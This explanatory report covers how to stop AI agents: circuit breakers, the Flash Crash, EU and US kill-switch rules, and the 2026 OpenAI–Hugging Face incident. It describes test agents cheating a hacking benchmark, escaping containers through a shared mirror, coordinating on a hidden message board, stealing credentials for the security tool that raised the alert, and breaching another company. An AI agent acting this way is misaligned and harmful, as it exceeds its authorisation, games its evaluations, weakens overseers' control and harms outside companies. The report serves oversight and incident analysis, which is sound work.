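- Half-open: after that time, the breaker lets a few requests through as a trial. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

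Programmers usually use circuit breakers to avoid overloading a service that has begun to fail, so the breakers count errors. But a harmful agent may cause no errors, as with the script that successfully deleted 48,218 files. A breaker for agents therefore has to count deletions, payments or messages as well. The half-open state is also risky when actions are irreversible, because a trial email that the breaker lets through goes to a real customer. A person should decide when to close the breaker in such cases.

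Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels for markets where agents trade with one another. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, might first trigger higher fees or rate limits for particular agents. In a serious case, the system would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

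In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. When other automated traders began rapidly passing contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. By 2:45:27 the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds.

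At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, according to the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010). When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The selling program that had set off the fall carried on until about 2:51, so the pause worked without stopping it, by giving buyers time to return. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market.

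Other automatic stops made matters worse that afternoon. Many trading firms' programs paused when prices moved too far. These firms withdrew from the market for individual shares at about the same time, leaving some sellers with no real buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

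The exchange's pause stopped all trading in the E-Mini, while each firm's pause removed only that firm from the market. Stopping only some of the agents that depend on each other could cause a similar problem. If a breaker stops the agent that checks payments but not the one that ships orders, the company may send out goods that nobody has paid for. Engineers need to decide which agents must stop together. The exchange's five-second pause was long enough for trading programs and people already watching the market, but someone who first has to work out what an agent has done would need more time.

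### Stopping safely, and who may do it

Some systems are dangerous when they halt halfway. An agent stopped while moving customer accounts to a new database may leave some in both databases and others in neither, and the company then has to finish the move or take steps to reverse it. If an agent controls a building's cooling, killing it could leave the cooling off. Engineers therefore need to define a safe state in advance, such as having an ordinary thermostat control the cooling.

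Reaching a safe state takes time, so a company could allow 20 seconds for it and then kill whatever is still running. For the account-corrupting agent, those 20 seconds would cost another $400. The harness or another ordinary program should carry out the shutdown steps, because the model may be what has failed.

Someone also needs clear authority to act, which Knight Capital's staff lacked. For most agents, a needless stop does less harm than a late one, so anyone on duty should be able to order a stop, while restarting could require someone more senior. A payment service may need a stricter rule, because a malicious or mistaken employee could do serious harm by shutting it down.

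The post on tianpan.co adds that different teams often own the agent, the off switch and the software release process. Each team can make a sensible change that makes the agent slower to stop without anyone noticing. The post recommends making one team responsible for the total time it takes to stop the agent and giving that team authority over other teams' changes. Stopping an agent at another company requires a similar agreement in advance, with a named contact and a response time.

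### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, override their output and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The systems must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for judgement.

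These rules don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such systems include those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that screens job applicants would probably need a stop button under these rules, but one that repairs a login module probably wouldn't.

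Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and doesn't define a safe state. It also doesn't mention agents or jobs that the system has started elsewhere. A button that ended only the model's loop might look compliant even if a script kept rejecting applicants, but a regulator could reasonably find that the system had not halted. Under the amending regulation, the Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on these requirements, which could fill some of the gaps.

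### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to chair their caucus from January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it.

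The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

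After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a full shutdown. Serious incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

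Shutting off a model at its provider would end the loop of every agent that relies on it, including agents at thousands of companies unconnected to the incident. An agent that could switch to another provider's model might continue. The shutdown would not kill scripts the agents had already started, cancel their scheduled jobs or revoke their credentials at other services. Suspending particular accounts or patterns of use is more precise, but only if the provider can identify the right ones.

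The bill tells the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But it sets no maximum time for a stop and doesn't define "shut down" in technical terms. The department would have 90 days to write binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards, which might settle these points. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so a report could arrive long after a fast agent had finished.

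Lieu and Moran's bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced it. The breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent gets out. Even then, the bill would not cover an unreleased model.

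## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and many of the agents looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were responsible.

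The times below are in UTC and come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report is detailed, but OpenAI is describing its own failure, and the outside reviewers it invited examined only part of what happened.

### A package mirror that linked separate runs

OpenAI gave each test run its own container. The agent inside could use a command line, Python and other tools the task required. Separate rules governed network access, and containers running ExploitGym had no direct internet access. When an agent needed a software package, its container contacted an internal package mirror, which ran a program called Artifactory.

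To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block risky hacking requests in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors the company uses elsewhere to check models' written reasoning also did not run on these tests. Without these safeguards, containing the agents depended almost entirely on the test environment.

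Many runs used the same mirror and, until July, the same credential. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory doesn't keep different users' activity apart. An agent could see what agents in other containers had fetched and leave messages for them. The mirror also had its own internet connection, so an agent that found a flaw in the mirror could reach the outside world through it.

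The benchmark also gave agents a reason to look for flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on the mirror.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular gap, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%. If the runs are properly separate, only an agent that finds the gap can use it, but a shared mirror lets that agent tell the others.

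### Eleven weeks of warning signs

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known unexpected file to the mirror | No known response |
| 12 May | Left a note on the mirror asking for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
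| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the mirror | An alert about network scanning followed on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the mirror offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day or less after tests resumed on 7 July | No known response |

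OpenAI detected the problem at least twice before anyone took the mirror offline. In late May, the people who saw the warning signs did not tell everyone who needed to know. On 27 June, on-call responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they let the run continue.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

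The decision on 27 June looks poor even without hindsight, because a company can usually repeat a test. As an illustration, if stopping the run would have cost $50,000 and a real escape could have caused $5 million of damage, stopping first would have made sense if the probability of an escape was above about 1%. The responders already had evidence that the agents were moving beyond their containers.

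OpenAI responded more firmly in July. It took the mirror offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. But the new mirror still served many runs and had an internet connection. The permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it leave messages.

OpenAI says it trained the main model behind the July attack while the earlier message board and internet access existed. A later review found that the model's training had rewarded some forms of cheating and unauthorised communication. Rebuilding the mirror erased the old message board, but it could not remove habits learned in training. Those habits are part of the model, so clearing shared files or an agent's memory doesn't remove them either.

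### Three days from the test environment to Hugging Face

The agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July. Their first known access to confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems came at 04:38 on 11 July, just over three days later. They first ran a command on one of its servers at 16:07 that day. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). During the intrusion, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

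The main defences performed as follows.

| Defence | What was in place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A container for each run, inside a VM | On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the VM around them |
| Direct network limits | A block on outgoing connections | The block held when one of those agents tried to connect |
| Indirect network limits | Restrictions on requests to the mirror | The same agent then reached the internet through the mirror |
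| Narrow credentials | Different levels of access within Hugging Face | One server's temporary credential could not read the cluster's secrets, but broader credentials gave access to whole clusters |
| Rules on actions | An instruction to use only one specified flaw in each exercise | Many agents looked for other ways to pass |
| Review before action | No automatic reviewer in these tests | Agents did not have to wait for approval |
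| Reversal | Revoking credentials and rebuilding servers | This could remove access, but could not recall private data already copied |

The model could disregard the instruction to use only one flaw, because it was only text. OpenAI could have enforced a stricter rule outside the model, allowing each container to contact only its assigned target and a fixed store of approved packages. Agents could still have practised hacking the target, except in runs that needed a package outside that store.

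A separate action limit for each agent would probably have done little to reduce the damage. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions over five days, and METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. That averages only about 25 actions per agent, although the work was probably uneven and the two figures come from different records. Limiting the damage would have required a single limit shared by all the agents.

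The agents also affected companies that had nothing to do with the test. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

### What happened before the stop on 19 July

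Hugging Face's record of the intrusion ends on 13 July, but OpenAI's agents kept running. At 08:46 that day, they regained administrator access to the mirror. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the mirror and used it to get administrator access again. Other agents attacked the mirror's underlying servers the same day.

| Time on 19 July | Time since alert | Event |
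|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | A security tool flags unusual requests linked to the mirror |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents break out of a container and take control of the server beneath it |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates a new administrator account on the mirror |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | An agent takes over connections used by its own test |
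| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent solves its assigned exercise |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

Detection took far longer than anything else. The alert came just over six days after the agents regained administrator access on 13 July, and about eleven and a half days after their first outside connection on 8 July. It didn't reveal the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered the next day.

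The following 5 hours and 34 minutes included both the investigation and the decision to stop. OpenAI's timeline doesn't separate them, so it's unclear how long anyone spent deciding whether to act. The responders first had to connect the alert to a particular evaluation. Meanwhile the agents kept gaining access, including to credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm.

Stopping everything took longer still. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. In the early hours of that day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. Ending the models' loops would not have removed any of these. OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using this family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another saved version still in light use.

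Judging by Hugging Face's logs, the agents' speed was probably not the main difficulty. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily peak of 7,677 reconstructed actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. In the Claude Code case, by comparison, a script deleted 468 files a second. Someone watching the tests could have intervened before the agents had done most of this work. But the actions came from many runs, so a person watching one run might have seen little of the attack.

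### Two companies investigating one attack

Hugging Face had records of the attack on its servers but didn't know where it had started. OpenAI, which had records of agents leaving their containers, didn't know that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before publicly disclosing it on 16 July.

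The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July it got in touch again because its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that the credentials had already been revoked.

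OpenAI's later report says that Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's mirror and the same outside storage account. If it had found these by 17 July, comparing evidence that day could have revealed the link three days earlier.

A standard trace could not have connected the two halves of the incident, because the agents had reached Hugging Face through security flaws and other people's accounts. The identifiers for AI systems proposed by Chan and colleagues would also have been of limited use. OpenAI's software could attach an identifier to approved connections, but the agents had found unapproved ones. Hugging Face could refuse requests without an identifier, but this would shut out many ordinary users of its public website.

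Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from 17,613 actions logged between 9 and 13 July, which it groups into about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, a person would need more than 290 hours just to read the log. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

Evidence also remained outside both companies. On 25 September, outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They had recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that agents had left on a public service, where it had all stayed available for over two months. Hugging Face said it already had copies of these pieces and had revoked the credentials in July, but it had not known about this collection. The researchers began looking after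 learning that OpenAI's agents had tried in June to use a product made by their start-up, Parse.

### The independent review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

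The review also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI's first disclosure said they were trying to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had already found an answer that would pass, but in their reasoning they referred to a second check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Protecting only the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

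These findings have several limits. OpenAI restricted the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier training incidents and the events of 19 July. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

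The reviewers also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They caught errors in its work, including an early chart that was missing a large amount of data. Some of the agents' own records were also unreliable. The counts are therefore estimates, but the finding that there was a large coordinated attack doesn't depend on their exact values.

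METR acknowledges that reviewers face a conflict when they depend on a company's cooperation. It says that concern that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A review that included OpenAI's response could have examined why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

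### What OpenAI changed

In the days after the discovery, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to use a micro-VM, at first with no outgoing network access. It then removed the mirror from the environment. In its first disclosure, it said it was accepting stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity".

The longer-term design runs high-risk code in VM-based sandboxes, with separate network limits around the sandbox and the wider cluster. The cluster's limits add little protection if one stolen administrator credential can disable both layers. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet, potentially exposing part of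 OpenAI's research infrastructure.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning and actions:

- The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after it finds concerning activity.
- For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment.
- If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
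- OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short time.

These rules make pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, responders had already established that the activity was real, so a severe alert under the new rules would have led to a pause. On 19 July, if staff had been notified 30 minutes after the alert and had investigated for another 30 minutes, the pause would have come at about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the rules would not have protected Hugging Face without an earlier alert, because the attack there had ended six days before.

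OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. If every run is labeled correctly, responders would not have to find each one separately. They would still have to remove accounts, jobs and stolen credentials. OpenAI also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. This matters because the tests resumed in July before leaders understood what had happened.

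The changes slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI has not given a cost for the delay, so it's hard to compare with the cost of stopping one evaluation in June.

### Claims that rely on hindsight

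OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One day would have been enough time to stop the tests if staff had followed the new pause rule.

But the claim comes from running the system on an incident OpenAI had already studied. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A good result on the same events doesn't show how well the system would catch a different kind of escape, or how many false alarms it would raise. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it.

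OpenAI also ran Codex's auto-review on some of the transcripts. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. This suggests that a reviewer could have interrupted the attack, but this test was also run after the fact. ExploitGym is hard to review because even an agent doing the exercise correctly is attacking software, and OpenAI says its product classifiers would have flagged this work as unsafe. A useful reviewer for such tests has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else, and how often it wrongly flags permitted hacking matters as much as how many dangerous actions it catches.

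A further experiment found that the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven agents might have been too few to coordinate such a large attack, but a single agent that escaped could still have done serious damage.

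### Whether better isolation would have been enough

One explanation is that this was an ordinary failure to keep systems separate. Runs that OpenAI wanted to isolate shared a mirror that was connected to the internet, many used the same credential, and one server's kernel had a recently published flaw. These are common mistakes with known fixes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which treats models as untrusted programs, likewise attributes such escapes to incomplete boundaries. On this view, OpenAI could have prevented the breach without understanding the agents' reasoning.

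OpenAI accepts that its security was inadequate but argues that better security alone will not be enough. Its agents found previously unknown flaws in the mirror, then found more after OpenAI repaired it. They also kept working on impossible tasks when they could have stopped. OpenAI now wants to train models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

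The agents' conduct supports the case for such training. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack. Many of their runs may have ended first, but some refused, and one described breaking into Hugging Face's servers as "clearly unethical". Other agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Both groups faced the same boundaries, so differences in behaviour affected how many agents took part. But the refusals could not protect Hugging Face, because enough other agents continued.

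Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, goes further in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, describes it more calmly in Fortune (2026), saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do. The two views are compatible, since an agent can break into another company's servers without intending harm.

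For this test, the case for better isolation is stronger. The agents didn't need a live internet connection to attack a practice target, and a store of approved packages with no connection of its own would have closed the route they used. Training might have reduced the number of attempts, but OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and could not rely on every one to behave well. Isolation offers less protection when an agent needs internet access and powerful credentials to do its job, as many agents deployed by companies do. The company then depends more on the model behaving well and on someone being ready to stop it.
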